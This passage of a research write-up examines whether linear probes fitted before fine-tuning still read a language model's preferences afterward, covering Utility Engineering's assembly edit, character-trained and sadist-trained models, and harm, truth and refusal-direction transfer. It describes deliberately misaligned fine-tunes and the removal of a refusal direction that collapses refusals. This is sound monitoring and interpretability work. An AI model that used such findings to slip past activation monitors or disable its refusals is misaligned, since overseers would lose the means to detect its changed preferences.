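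The edit also made the model's free-text answers match its utilities less often. The model named its highest-utility option in 36.6% of open-ended questions before the edit and 30.0% after it. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still uses its underlying utilities. That reading is generous, because the score fell by almost a fifth and the paper gives neither the number of questions nor the score that guessing would produce. It would be more informative to score the edited model's free-text answers against both its old and new utilities. If they fitted the old ones better, the edit would have changed forced choices without changing what the model says elsewhere.

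Some evidence suggests that the edit has a broader effect. On a plot of utilities for US policy proposals, the edited model is apart from the tight cluster that most language models form. But those utilities also come from forced choices, the same format the edit trained the model on.

### New pairs of familiar outcomes

The 12,746 questions each pair two of only 373 outcomes, so each outcome appears in about 68 questions on average. Mazeika and colleagues report using 80% of the questions for training and 20% for testing. If they assigned questions at random, the average outcome appeared in about 55 training questions and 14 test questions, and almost no test question contained an outcome the model had not seen in training.

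The training and test sets almost certainly share outcomes, though the paper doesn't say so outright. If 75 of the 373 outcomes had been reserved for testing, about a third of all questions would have paired a reserved outcome with a training outcome. A clean split would have had to discard those questions, but the two sets together contain all 12,746.

The 90.6% therefore measures how well the model handles new pairs of familiar outcomes. This is a form of generalisation, because memorising the answers to the training questions would not help with new pairs. But a model could also reach this score by learning a separate value for each of the 373 outcome texts, without learning a rule that applies to new ones.

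An old probe could give quite different results in these two cases. If the model learned a value for each text, the activations for those texts may change while those for all other outcomes stay roughly the same. A broader change, such as giving less weight to money, should affect trained and untrained outcomes alike. It makes sense to elicit the edited model's utilities for both groups, then score the old probe on each group separately.

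### How an old probe's score can change

The old probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ stay fixed, so its score for an outcome can change only if the activation does. Let $h_o$ be the original model's activation for outcome $o$, and let the edited model's activation for the same text be $h_o + d_o$. The old score is $s_o = w^\top h_o + b$, and the new one is

$$s'_o = w^\top (h_o + d_o) + b = s_o + w^\top d_o$$

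The edit changes the probe's score for an outcome by $w^\top d_o$. Most of the change in the activation may not affect the score, because a change at right angles to $w$ has no effect on it, however large the change is. In Llama-3.1-8B, where activations have 4,096 entries, a direction unrelated to $w$ typically has a cosine similarity with it of around 1/64 in size, so a change in that direction moves the score about 1/64 as far as an equally large change along $w$.

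Now let $u_o$ and $u'_o$ be the outcome's utilities before and after the edit, and suppose for simplicity that the probe predicted the old ones perfectly. For it to predict the new ones as well, we need

$$w^\top d_o = u'_o - u_o + k$$

for every outcome, with the same constant $k$. If the kayak's utility falls by 2, its score must fall by 2 relative to the outcomes whose utilities did not change. An edit that changes the activations a lot but moves the kayak and the parrot equally along $w$ leaves the probe's comparison of the two exactly as it was.

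It helps to separate the average change over all outcomes, $\bar{d}$, from what is particular to each one:

$$w^\top d_o = w^\top \bar{d} + w^\top (d_o - \bar{d})$$

The first part adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another and contains no information about the new preferences. Only the second part can change the probe's ranking.

To test whether a probe follows an edit, a researcher can compute $w^\top d_o$ for a few hundred outcomes and plot it against the change in utility. A slope near 1 means the probe follows the edit fully, and a slope near 0 means it doesn't follow it at all. The researcher has to standardise the two sets of utilities first, as Gilg and colleagues did before comparing their personas' topic preferences. If the edit changed only a few utilities, most of the plot will be measurement noise around zero, so it would be better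 to include many test outcomes whose utilities clearly changed.

### Four possible results

The table uses invented numbers to show how this could turn out for five outcomes. The edit swaps the utilities of the kayak and the parrot and changes nothing else. Each of the last four columns gives an old probe's scores in one possible case.

| | Old utility | New utility | Probe reads the new utilities | Probe reads the old utilities | Probe reads neither | Right order, shifted and rescaled |
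|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You receive a horse | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| You receive a kayak | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 4.5 |
| You receive a coffee mug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| You receive a pet parrot | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 5.5 |
| A government shutdown occurs | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| *r* with new utilities | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| *r* with old utilities | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
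| Pairs in the new order | 70% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 50% | 100% |

(Ties count as half right.)

The Pearson correlation cannot distinguish a probe that reads the new utilities exactly from one whose scores differ from them only in zero point and scale. Both have an $r$ of 1 with the new utilities and 0.6 with the old ones, and pairwise accuracy doesn't separate them either. The difference is often harmless, but it matters when someone uses the raw scores, for example to flag every outcome that scores above 3. That rule would flag none of the five outcomes on the original model and all of them, including the shutdown, after the shift.

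A change of scale also changes the predicted choice probabilities. With variances of 1, the exact probe predicts a 92% chance that the model picks the parrot over the kayak, and the rescaled probe predicts 76%. Comparing these predictions with how often the edited model picks the parrot would reveal the new scale but not the shift, which cancels when one option's utility is subtracted from the other's.

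A probe that reads only the old utilities still has a correlation of 0.6 with the new ones, which is the utility-correlation baseline. A noisy probe that follows the edit could have the same correlation. Each probe's correlation with the old utilities helps to tell them apart. It is 1 for the first probe and would be about 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) for the noisy one, if the noisy probe's errors are unrelated to either ranking.

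Correlations are least informative about a probe that has moved part of the way. Suppose its scores are the average of the old and new utilities, which in the table would be 2, 0, 0, 0 and −2. Its correlation with the new utilities is 0.89, which looks like success, and its correlation with the old ones is also 0.89. In general, a probe halfway between two equally spread sets of utilities that correlate at $\rho$ has a correlation with each of

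$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If the edit is mild and $\rho$ is 0.9, that comes to 0.97. Correlating the change in score with the change in utility doesn't solve the problem, because a probe that moves exactly half as far as it should still has a correlation of 1. Regressing the change in score on the change in utility does reveal the shortfall, because the slope is 0.5, provided the probe's scores were on the same scale as the utilities before the edit.

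A probe that reads neither the original nor the edited utilities has an $r$ near zero with both. The edited model may represent its utilities along a different direction, or it may no longer represent them in a form that any linear probe can read.

### What this edit probably does to an old probe

The rest of this argument is inference, since no probe readings exist for the assembly edit.

The simplest way to learn the new choices may be to change only the readout, the later computation that turns what the model represents into an answer. Imagine that the model represents the kayak as an outcome about sport and the parrot as one about animals, and that it compares them by giving sport a weight of 2 and animals a weight of 1. It picks the kayak. If training swaps the two weights, it picks the parrot, although its representation of each outcome is exactly what it was. In symbols, suppose the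 model picks $x$ over $y$ when

$$a^\top (h_x - h_y) > 0$$

and the edit replaces $a$ with $a'$. Every $d_o$ is then zero. An old probe would report the old utilities without error while the model's choices followed the new ones, even though the model had no hidden preference for the kayak.

The second loss makes this outcome more likely. It penalises changes to activations on ordinary instructions and replies, but not on the comparison prompts. A change that takes effect only after the words "Option A" and "Option B" therefore barely increases this loss. Changing how the model represents kayaks in general would increase it wherever kayaks come up in the Magpie text. An outcome presented alone isn't much like a typical instruction, but it isn't like a comparison either.

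However, there is a good argument that a preference edit also changes how the model processes an outcome presented alone. The same weights process "You receive a kayak" whether it stands alone or appears as Option A. The loss depends on the answer letter, but training passes the error back through every layer that contributed to it, including those that process the outcome's words. Mazeika and colleagues report training all parameters except the output head. Their optimiser, AdamW, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so even weights with little influence on the answer can move noticeably.

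Steering results suggest that what the probe reads in the activation can influence the answer. Gilg and colleagues could control nearly all of Gemma's choices by adding their probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. Training could change the answer in the same way, by changing how strongly the model's activation points along that direction when it reads "kayak". But it could also change the answer without using that direction, since removing the direction altogether left nearly all of Gemma's choices unchanged. This evidence comes from choices between tasks, and from a different model.

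If the assembly's preferences differ from the model's in a few broad ways, such as being less left-leaning on policy, reweighting existing features could account for most of the new choices. If they differ in ways specific to single outcomes, the model has to store something new about each outcome, plausibly at that outcome's tokens. Because six new citizens answer each question, some of the target is noise, but noise in one question doesn't carry over to new pairs. The 90.6% on new pairs is consistent with either explanation.

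Other fine-tuned models give a reason to doubt that the activations would stay the same. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes with their originals. They averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens over 10,000 samples of unrelated text. Adding this average difference to a model's activations as it wrote made it produce text like its fine-tuning data. A language-model agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without the results, the best agent identified it in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

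One of the 33 was a preference edit of sorts, a Qwen model that acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The difference in its activations pointed to cats even on unrelated text.

So $d_o$ is unlikely to be zero after a narrow edit. But Minder and colleagues measured an average, like $\bar{d}$. The same trace of "cat" in every activation would shift all the probe's scores equally, so it would not by itself place "You receive a cat" above "You receive a kayak". Their result is therefore evidence that the edit changes the activations, but not that an old probe would follow the new ranking.

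The shift may vary across outcomes. The average difference varied with the token's position, and later positions generally held less information about the training. Outcomes are short and differ in length. If the model receives only the outcome, the probe reads "You receive a kayak" at about the fifth token and a sentence about the federal budget several tokens later, so the edit could add a different amount to each. The old probe's ranking would then change for a reason unrelated to preferences. Placing the same long introduction before every outcome, during both fitting and testing, should reduce this error.

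The assembly edit probably leaves a fainter trace than fine-tuning left in most of those models. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the shift, and even one unrelated sample for every ten training samples made a clear difference. The penalty on hidden states should have a similar effect, since it directly discourages changes to them on ordinary text. In some of Minder and colleagues' models, the added text also weakened what the fine-tuning was meant to teach, but here the 90.6% agreement shows that the model learned the new choices despite the penalty.

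After this edit, the probe's readings will most likely still reflect mostly the old utilities but shift partway towards the new ones, with a larger shift for the 373 trained outcomes than for others. This prediction deserves only modest confidence, because Gilg and colleagues got mixed results when they tested old probes on models with edited weights, and they used tasks instead of outcomes.

A simple experiment would help decide between the two accounts. A researcher could run the old probe on each outcome in both models, once with the outcome alone and once with it as Option A of a comparison, reading the activation at the end of Option A's text. That activation cannot depend on Option B or the request for an answer, because both come later. If the scores don't follow the new utilities in either case, the change is probably in the readout. If they follow them only inside the comparison,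 the model has learned to evaluate outcomes differently when the prompt sets up a choice, and a probe that reads outcomes alone would not detect this. The probe was trained on outcomes alone, so the researcher would first have to check that it also works inside comparisons on the original model.

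## Old utility probes tested on models with edited weights

Gilg and colleagues ran old probes on models with edited weights in two experiments on preferences between tasks, and got seemingly opposite results. A probe fitted on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted the preferences of eleven character-trained versions of that model better than the utility-correlation baseline did. A probe fitted on Qwen-3.5-122B was almost useless after further training had made the model sadistic.

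Nobody seems to have run such a test on outcomes. Neither the first version of *Utility Engineering*, from February 2025, nor the NeurIPS version reports a probe reading from the model that Mazeika and colleagues edited. A non-exhaustive search of preprints posted since June 2025 also found no such test.

The closest papers train probes to predict labels from a dataset rather than the model's own utilities. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains a probe at each layer to tell the chosen reply in a preference dataset from the rejected one. Kirin compared a similar probe across stages of training. In version 2 of that study, the probe was right on 55.5% of pairs for the base Ouro model, and on 56.5% and 57.0% for two further-trained versions. The labels in both papers stay the same whatever the model prefers, so their results can't show whether a probe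 follows a change in the model's utilities.

### Eleven characters

The character-trained models come from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned three open models to take on personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. The method builds on Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide training, and adds synthetic text in which the model reflects on itself. The models' choices before and after training showed clear changes in preference.

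Gilg and colleagues used the versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each a LoRA adapter that they merged into the model's weights. They tested ten characters and a misaligned variant, for a total of eleven, the same number of personas as in *Open Character Training*. In their bibliography, however, they describe the set as eleven characters plus a separate misaligned variant, which would make twelve.

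The researchers measured utilities on 1,000 tasks and applied the old probe to the activations of each edited model. The task text stayed the same, so differences in the probe's readings came from the weights. For all eleven versions, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the edited model's utilities than the original model's utilities did.

The misaligned version is the hardest case, with a baseline of −0.14. Gilg and colleagues give *r* = 0.25 for the probe, which could be the correlation itself or the gain over the baseline. If it is the gain, the correlation is 0.11, and the probe would account for about 1% of the variation in the misaligned model's utilities instead of 6%. They plot the values for the other ten characters but don't give the numbers.

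A LessWrong comment by gilg_oscar, the paper's lead author, appears to describe an early run of this test, done before the misaligned model was available. It reports that the probes consistently beat the utility correlation but work "less well" on personas that differ more from the Assistant.

### When an old probe can beat the baseline without following the edit

An old probe can beat a positive baseline without picking up anything about the edit, so beating the baseline in all eleven comparisons is not decisive. The baseline compares two sets of measured utilities, and both contain random error. Training a probe on thousands of tasks averages out some of the error in the old utilities, so its predictions may be closer to the original model's real preferences than the measured utilities are.

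Let $m$ and $m'$ be the measured utilities of the original and the edited model, $R$ the reliability of $m$, and $s$ the scores of a probe that ignores the edit entirely. If the probe's errors and the measurement errors are unrelated to the edited model's utilities, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{corr}(s,m')}{\mathrm{corr}(m,m')}=\frac{\mathrm{corr}(s,m)}{R}$$

The left side is the probe's score divided by the baseline, and the right side is its test score on the original model divided by the reliability of that model's utilities. When the test score is higher than the reliability, the probe beats a positive baseline even though it still reads only the old preferences.

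A probe that ignores the edit can score above the baseline when the test score is higher than the reliability. This isn't a concern on Gemma, where the test score was lower. It could be on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, because small models choose less consistently. With a test score of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.7, for example, such a probe would score 0.57 against a baseline of 0.50.

Random error cannot explain the misaligned version's result in this way. If the baseline is negative, the same formula gives a probe that ignores the edit a negative score. A correlation of 0.11 or 0.25 on 1,000 tasks is clearly above zero, because the standard error is about 0.03. The misaligned version is therefore the best evidence in this experiment that an old probe can pick up some of the preferences that training puts into the weights, though its correlation is small.

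The control suggested earlier for prompted personas would help with the other ten. A researcher could correlate the old probe's scores on the original model with each edited model's utilities, then measure how much the correlation rises when the probe reads the edited model's activations. The researcher should also choose the layer beforehand, using the original model.

Even a clear success here would apply mainly to ordinary chat. *character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a LessWrong post, reports that the same kind of model expresses its persona less when it works in a loop with tools. A classifier that recognised the personas well in chat replies did worse on emails the models wrote as part of an agentic task. A probe fitted and tested on single chat prompts may therefore give a misleading picture of the preferences that guide such a model as an agent.

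### The sadist

For the second experiment, Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B themselves, in one pass over 1,485 examples. Half of these were replies in the voice of a sadist. The other half, included to keep the model coherent, were medical and financial replies from research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more broadly. Only half of the sadist examples had a prompt that described the persona, so that the model would learn to be a sadist without being told.

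The training worked. The edited model picked the harmful task in 78% of the relevant pairs and refused only 4% of the time. Its scores on tests of knowledge and school mathematics stayed within about a percentage point of the original's. Its ranking of topics reversed, putting harmful requests, security and legal tasks, and attempts to manipulate a model near the top and mathematics at the bottom.

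The researchers then compared the two models on 1,207 tasks for which they had utilities from both.

| Probe fitted on | Applied to | *r* with that model's own utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | Original Qwen | 0.94 |
| Original Qwen | Sadist | −0.10 |
| Sadist | Sadist | 0.71 |
| Sadist | Original Qwen | 0.05 |

(The 0.71 comes from a separate set of 1,000 held-out tasks.)

All four figures are from layer 38, where each probe was most accurate on its own model. With 1,207 tasks, the 95% margin of error on each transfer score is about ±0.06, so the score of −0.10 is slightly but reliably below zero, while the score of 0.05 could be zero.

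The refitted probe's score of 0.71 shows that the sadist's utilities can still be read from its activations. It also means that the measured utilities have a reliability of at least 0.5, so a perfect probe could have scored 0.71 or more. Measurement error therefore can't account for the old probe's drop to −0.10.

A smaller test set makes a correlation less precise but not systematically lower, so it doesn't explain the refitted probe's lower accuracy, although Gilg and colleagues attribute part of the difference to it. They also suggest that refusals add noise to the sadist's fitted utilities, which is possible, but the model rarely refused.

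### The missing baseline

Gilg and colleagues don't report a utility-correlation baseline for the sadist, which is needed to interpret the score of −0.10. The reversed ranking of topics suggests the baseline is negative but doesn't show how negative. The table below uses assumed baselines to show three quite different situations that would all produce a score of −0.10.

| What the old probe does on the sadist | Assumed baseline | *r* with old utilities | *r* with new utilities |
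|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the old utilities as accurately as before | −0.11 | 0.94 | −0.10 |
| Has moved 29% of the way to the new utilities, without noise | −0.50 | 0.91 | −0.10 |
| Reads almost nothing of either | −0.50 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

In the second and third rows, the probe beats the baseline by 0.40, slightly more than the largest possible gain on the misaligned Llama (0.39). If the baseline were −0.50, the sadist would count as another success under the rule that counted eleven successes out of eleven, even though the probe in the third row barely tracks the model's utilities.

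The first row is plausible because Gemma's evil persona also favoured harmful requests, yet its baseline was only −0.146. Topics account for only part of the ranking, so two rankings can reverse the order of topics and still agree on many tasks within each topic. If the Qwen baseline is similar, the old probe's score is roughly what we would expect if it still measured the original model's preferences.

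However, the test in the other direction doesn't fit this explanation. With a baseline of −0.11, a sadist probe that simply repeated the sadist's utilities on the original model would score about −0.08. The actual score was 0.05, and −0.08 is outside its margin of error. So at least one of the two probes does not simply repeat the utilities it was trained on.

Gilg and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning installed "a preference structure that is at least partly distinct" from the original. They may be right, but the old probe's score isn't enough to show it. Correlating the probe's predictions on the sadist with the original model's utilities would be a useful test. A correlation near 0.9 would mean that the probe still reads mostly the old utilities, and one near zero would mean that it no longer reads them. The baseline needs no new experiment, because Gilg and colleagues already have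 both sets of utilities.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Character-trained Llama | Sadist Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 billion parameters, all used for every token | 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion used for each token |
| Training | LoRA, on distilled and introspective data | Fine-tuning on 1,485 replies, LoRA or full not stated |
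| Edited models | 11 | 1 |
| Persona prompt during the test | No | Yes |
| Bar for success | Beating the utility correlation | A high correlation, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 for prompted personas |
| Result for the old probe | Above the baseline on 11 of 11 | −0.10, baseline not reported |

The persona prompt is the most serious confound. Gilg and colleagues used a prompt describing the persona when they read the sadist's activations and measured its utilities, but the original Qwen had no such prompt. The drop could therefore come from the prompt, the new weights or both.

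A prompt alone can make an old probe fail. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the probe scored −0.16 on an unedited Gemma prompted to be a sadist, though the later experiment gave a positive score. The evil prompt also changed the probe's readings less on unedited Qwen than on Gemma, so the old Qwen probe might have failed on a sadist even without weight edits.

This also undermines the comparison Gilg and colleagues use to argue that transfer through the weights is much weaker than transfer through prompts. They compare the sadist with a typical range of 0.4 to 0.7, which comes from Gemma and from a mixture of personas, most of them much closer to the Assistant than a sadist is. A fair comparison would use a sadist prompt on the original Qwen.

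Model size is another possible explanation. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a small model may compress the preferences of different personas into shared directions, while a large one has room to keep them separate. They proposed this after two negative results on Qwen, one with the sadist persona and one with steering. But the same Qwen probe followed milder changes well, such as one altered sentence in a biography, which would be surprising if the large model kept every persona's preferences separate. Size may still matter for more extreme personas, but Llama and Qwen also differ in architecture and training, so comparing one model of each size cannot show whether size is the cause.

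Another possibility, given that steering failed, is that Qwen's probe reads features that don't influence the choice and that the training left unchanged. This is hard to assess because Gilg and colleagues report successful steering only on Gemma, so they have no causal evidence about the Llama probe either.

The training recipe could also matter. The two recipes use different data, and only one is known to use LoRA. Nobody has compared how LoRA and full fine-tuning affect an old utility probe.

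A simpler explanation is that both results follow the same pattern, in which old probes get worse as the new preferences move further from the old ones. The comment about personas "more different from the assistant" and the low score on the misaligned Llama both suggest this. The plain correlations for the two most extreme characters are also fairly close, at 0.11 or 0.25 for the misaligned Llama and −0.10 for the sadist, so the old probe reveals very little about what either model prefers. Much of the apparent contrast between "11 of 11" and a "near-null result" comes from the different criteria for success.

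An old probe can sometimes still read new preferences after they are trained into the weights, as in the misaligned Llama. In the sadist, however, a probe with a correlation of 0.94 before the edit was useless afterwards, even though the new utilities were still readable. The data can't separate the effects of the prompt, the model's size and architecture, the training recipe, and the distance between the old and new preferences.

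### What nobody has tested

The most important missing experiment is a test of an old probe on outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues trained their model directly on forced choices between outcomes, while the characters and the sadist learned from written replies. The assembly edit may have changed only the readout. Training a model to write like a different character involves no comparison prompts, so it is more likely to change how the model processes each request. If so, the character and sadist experiments are a favourable case for old probes, and an old probe might follow the new utilities less well after the assembly edit than it did on the milder Llama characters. This is an inference, and outcomes could also behave differently from tasks for other reasons.

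Gilg and colleagues also tested only one edited Qwen. They did not repeat the sadist training with other examples or a milder character, so it's unclear how much of the result is specific to that run. They did not steer an edited model with an old probe's direction either, so it's unknown whether the direction still influences choices after the probe's readings become inaccurate.

Another untested idea is to fit the old probe on several prompted personas before the edit. On unedited Gemma, increasing the number of training personas from one to four raised the average correlation on other personas from 0.49 to 0.71, with the total number of tasks held at 2,000. The choice of persona also matters. In the earlier write-up, a probe trained on a villain predicted the prompted sadist's utilities with a correlation of 0.68, while the Assistant's probe failed to predict them. A probe trained on prompted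 cruel preferences might also work better on cruel preferences produced by editing the weights, and a researcher could fit one without knowing exactly what the later training will do.

The confound between prompt and weights would be the easiest to remove. It takes four measurements on Qwen with the old probe, testing the original and the edited model each with and without the sadist prompt. Gilg and colleagues have already tested the original model without the prompt and the edited model with it. If the original model with the prompt also scored near −0.10, the prompt would be enough to explain the failure. If it scored well and the edited model failed without the prompt, the edited weights would be the cause.

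## What happens to probes for truth, harm and emotion after further training

Researchers have tested old probes on further-trained models more often for truth, harm and emotion than for utility. These tests are limited as evidence about preference edits, because an edit changes the correct labels. A truth probe can give the same scores after training and still be right, since Paris is still in France, but a utility probe has to change its scores to stay accurate once an edit makes the model prefer a parrot to a kayak.

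A truth probe that still works after further training therefore shows that the model kept a representation, but not that a utility probe would track edited preferences. The tests can still show how far training rotates a direction inside a model, and whether training changes how the model represents a text or only how it uses that representation.

### Harmful requests

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to separate unsafe requests from safe ones in four base models, then ran them unchanged on two models derived from each. One was the original developer's chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with the larger DeepSeek-R1.

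The 450 prompts came from XSTest, a test set in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. One asks how to kill a Python process and another how to kill a person. A classifier that used only the text reached an AUROC of 0.728, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models. On the successors, the probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

Tsatsos also measured each model's safety direction, which runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. Distillation rotated it by 30° to 35°, and chat training by 17° to 34°. The angle did not predict the change in AUC. Distillation also rotated 38 directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", by similar amounts, so the effect was not specific to safety.

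### How much separation survives a rotation

A rotation of 35° sounds as if it should damage a probe badly. Some geometry shows why it need not.

Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of activations in the successor, each with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. Let $\delta$ be the vector from the safe average to the unsafe average. The best linear probe lies along $\delta$, and it separates the two averages by $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$ units of spread. Call this separation $d'_{\text{own}}$. An old probe lies along a direction $\hat{w}$ of length one, at an angle $\theta$ to $\delta$. It separates the averages by only $\hat{w}^\top\delta = \lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta$, while the spread of its scores is still $\sigma$ because the clouds are round. Therefore

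$$d'_{\text{old}} = d'_{\text{own}}\cos\theta$$

To turn a separation into an AUC, take one random prompt from each class. The difference between their scores is normal, with a mean of $d'\sigma$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A probe trained on the distilled Llama-3.1-8B itself has an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a separation of 2.09. A rotation of 35.1° should reduce the separation by 18%, to 1.71, but the AUC by only about 0.04, to 0.886. The old probe's measured AUC was 0.897.

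| Distilled model | Rotation | Share of separation predicted ($\cos\theta$) | Share kept | AUC, old probe on base model | AUC, old probe on distilled model | AUC, distilled model's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
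| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

All four distilled models kept a larger share than the cosine rule predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. I think this explains the result only if the classes' clouds of activations aren't round. If they were round and the old probe lay along the old safety direction, the successor's own probe would gain from any new difference between the classes, and the share kept would still be $\cos\theta$.

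An example shows how the shape matters. Say the class averages differ by 2 along the old probe's direction, where each class has a spread of 1. Training adds a difference of 1.2 at right angles to it, where each class has a spread of 3. The safety direction has now rotated by 31°, and the old probe still has a separation of 2. The best new probe gains very little from such a noisy direction:

$$\sqrt{2^2 + (1.2/3)^2} \approx 2.04$$

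The old probe keeps 98% of the separation, although the cosine is 0.86. If the spread in the new direction were 0.5 instead of 3, the best new probe would reach 3.12 and the old one would keep only 64%. So the rule can underestimate or overestimate what the old probe keeps. It did both for the chat models, where two families kept more than the cosine and two kept less. The evidence that distilled models keep more is weak, since it rests on four values (*p* = 0.035).

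The small changes in AUC make the old probes look slightly better than they are, because the classes were easier to separate in all eight successors than in their base models. On each successor, the old probe's AUC was between 0.006 and 0.033 lower than that of the successor's own probe.

The old probes' thresholds transferred less well. On a second set of prompts, which sound harmful but are benign, the probes at their default threshold wrongly flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models, although the AUC on this set changed by at most 0.042. This looks like the shift described earlier for utility probes, in which the raw scores change but keep their order.

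The same geometry gives a rough estimate of how rotation could affect a utility probe. If activations were spread equally in all directions, an old probe's correlation with the new utilities would be the best linear probe's correlation times $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two probes. On Gilg and colleagues' sadist, the refitted probe reached 0.71, so a rotation of 35° would have left the old probe at about 0.58. The old probe scored −0.10, which would require a rotation of more than 90°. The ordinary drift that Tsatsos measured is far too small to explain the old probe's failure.

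Tsatsos also tried models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Their activations had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. He left them out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe survives change. A mild preference edit could also change a model too little for this test, so how far the activations moved is worth reporting alongside the probe's score.

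### Truth probes last, but refusal directions change

Du, Li and colleagues (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, 2025) tested truth probes on the base model Llama-3.1-8B and two models trained from it, one with only supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example replies) and one with the full chat training. They fitted each probe on five sets of true and false statements and tested it on a sixth. On the fine-tuned model, the base model's probe scored between 0.4 points below and 2.2 points above the fine-tuned model's own. On the chat model, the range was 2.3 points below to 3.8 above.

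The truth direction also continued to influence answers. Du and colleagues added it to the activations to turn "TRUE" answers into "FALSE" ones and vice versa. The base model's direction worked about as well in the trained models as their own directions did, with differences of at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal.

By contrast, Du and colleagues found that the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the trained models. They computed each model's direction from its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding the chat model's own direction made it refuse 100% of harmless requests, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Removing the chat model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%.

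This is a steering test, so it doesn't show that an old probe for harmful requests would fail. Tsatsos tested such a probe on the same pair of models, Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version, and its AUC rose by 0.017. The two results are compatible if the chat model still represents harmfulness much as the base model did but has learned to respond to it differently. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" may mostly have represented harmfulness.

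The contrast is also less sharp than it appears. The base model's direction did make the model with only supervised fine-tuning refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues also picked the most effective layer and token for each model's direction. If these differed between models, that alone could have lowered the cosine similarity.

Refusal is a closer analogy for preference edits than truth is, because chat training is meant to change which requests a model refuses, just as a preference edit is meant to change what a model picks. Chat training isn't meant to change which statements are true. If the analogy holds, a utility direction found before the edit may stop steering the model's choices afterward, even while a probe trained before the edit still gives sensible readings from the model's activations.

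### Training can change the answer and leave the text alone

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, separated what a model represents about a text from how it turns this into an answer. He studied six open base models and their chat versions. In the main task, the models classified German texts as written by a person or by an AI, using a one-word answer. He measured the answers with the separation $d'$ defined above, computed from how strongly the model leaned towards "AI" for each text. A negative value means the model leaned towards "AI" more for human texts than for AI ones.

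Probes separated the two kinds of text in every model, but the models' answers mostly didn't. Further training reduced the separation in the answers, lowering $d'$ by an average of 0.34.

Laubrock then tested each base model's probes on its trained version, and the trained version's probes on the base model. When the probes read the tokens of the text, the average loss was at most 0.15 at any depth. When they read the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss was 0.7 to 1.9 in the top third of the network. Many of the text probes were so accurate that a moderate loss would not have shown. The short chat messages are the fairest test because the probes had room to get worse there, and the largest loss for any model on them was 0.16.

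Swapping activations between two versions of a model gave causal evidence. In Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model, $d'$ on textbook summaries was 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning. At layer 16, Laubrock gave the base model the fine-tuned model's activations for the tokens of the text, and $d'$ stayed at 0.43. When he instead swapped the activations for the question that followed the text, it fell to −0.42. The reverse swap of the question's activations raised the fine-tuned model to 0.41. (The −0.42 is lower than either version scored on its own, so such hybrids can have effects of their own.)

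In the lower layers of Apertus, the text's own activations did carry part of the change. Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were a stronger exception. Probes at the end of the prompt could identify the true ones perfectly in every base model, but several of the models answered badly until they were fine-tuned. In OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement alone transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12, so fine-tuning had changed how this model represents negated statements as well as how it answers.

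These results suggest that the choice of token could affect whether a utility probe trained before an edit tracks the new utilities afterward. Gilg and colleagues' probes read a token at the boundary between the user's message and the reply. Laubrock cites earlier evidence that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at such tokens. A probe there may be more likely to track the new utilities, but also more likely to stop working, while a probe at the outcome's last word may be more likely to keep reading the old utilities. Nobody seems to have compared the two on the same edited model.

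### Two thousand judgments

Laubrock also trained the OLMo 2 base model himself. Every run used the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some runs added 1,994 judgments of whether a human or an AI wrote a news text, with either correct or random labels. Another run added an unrelated question about the same texts.

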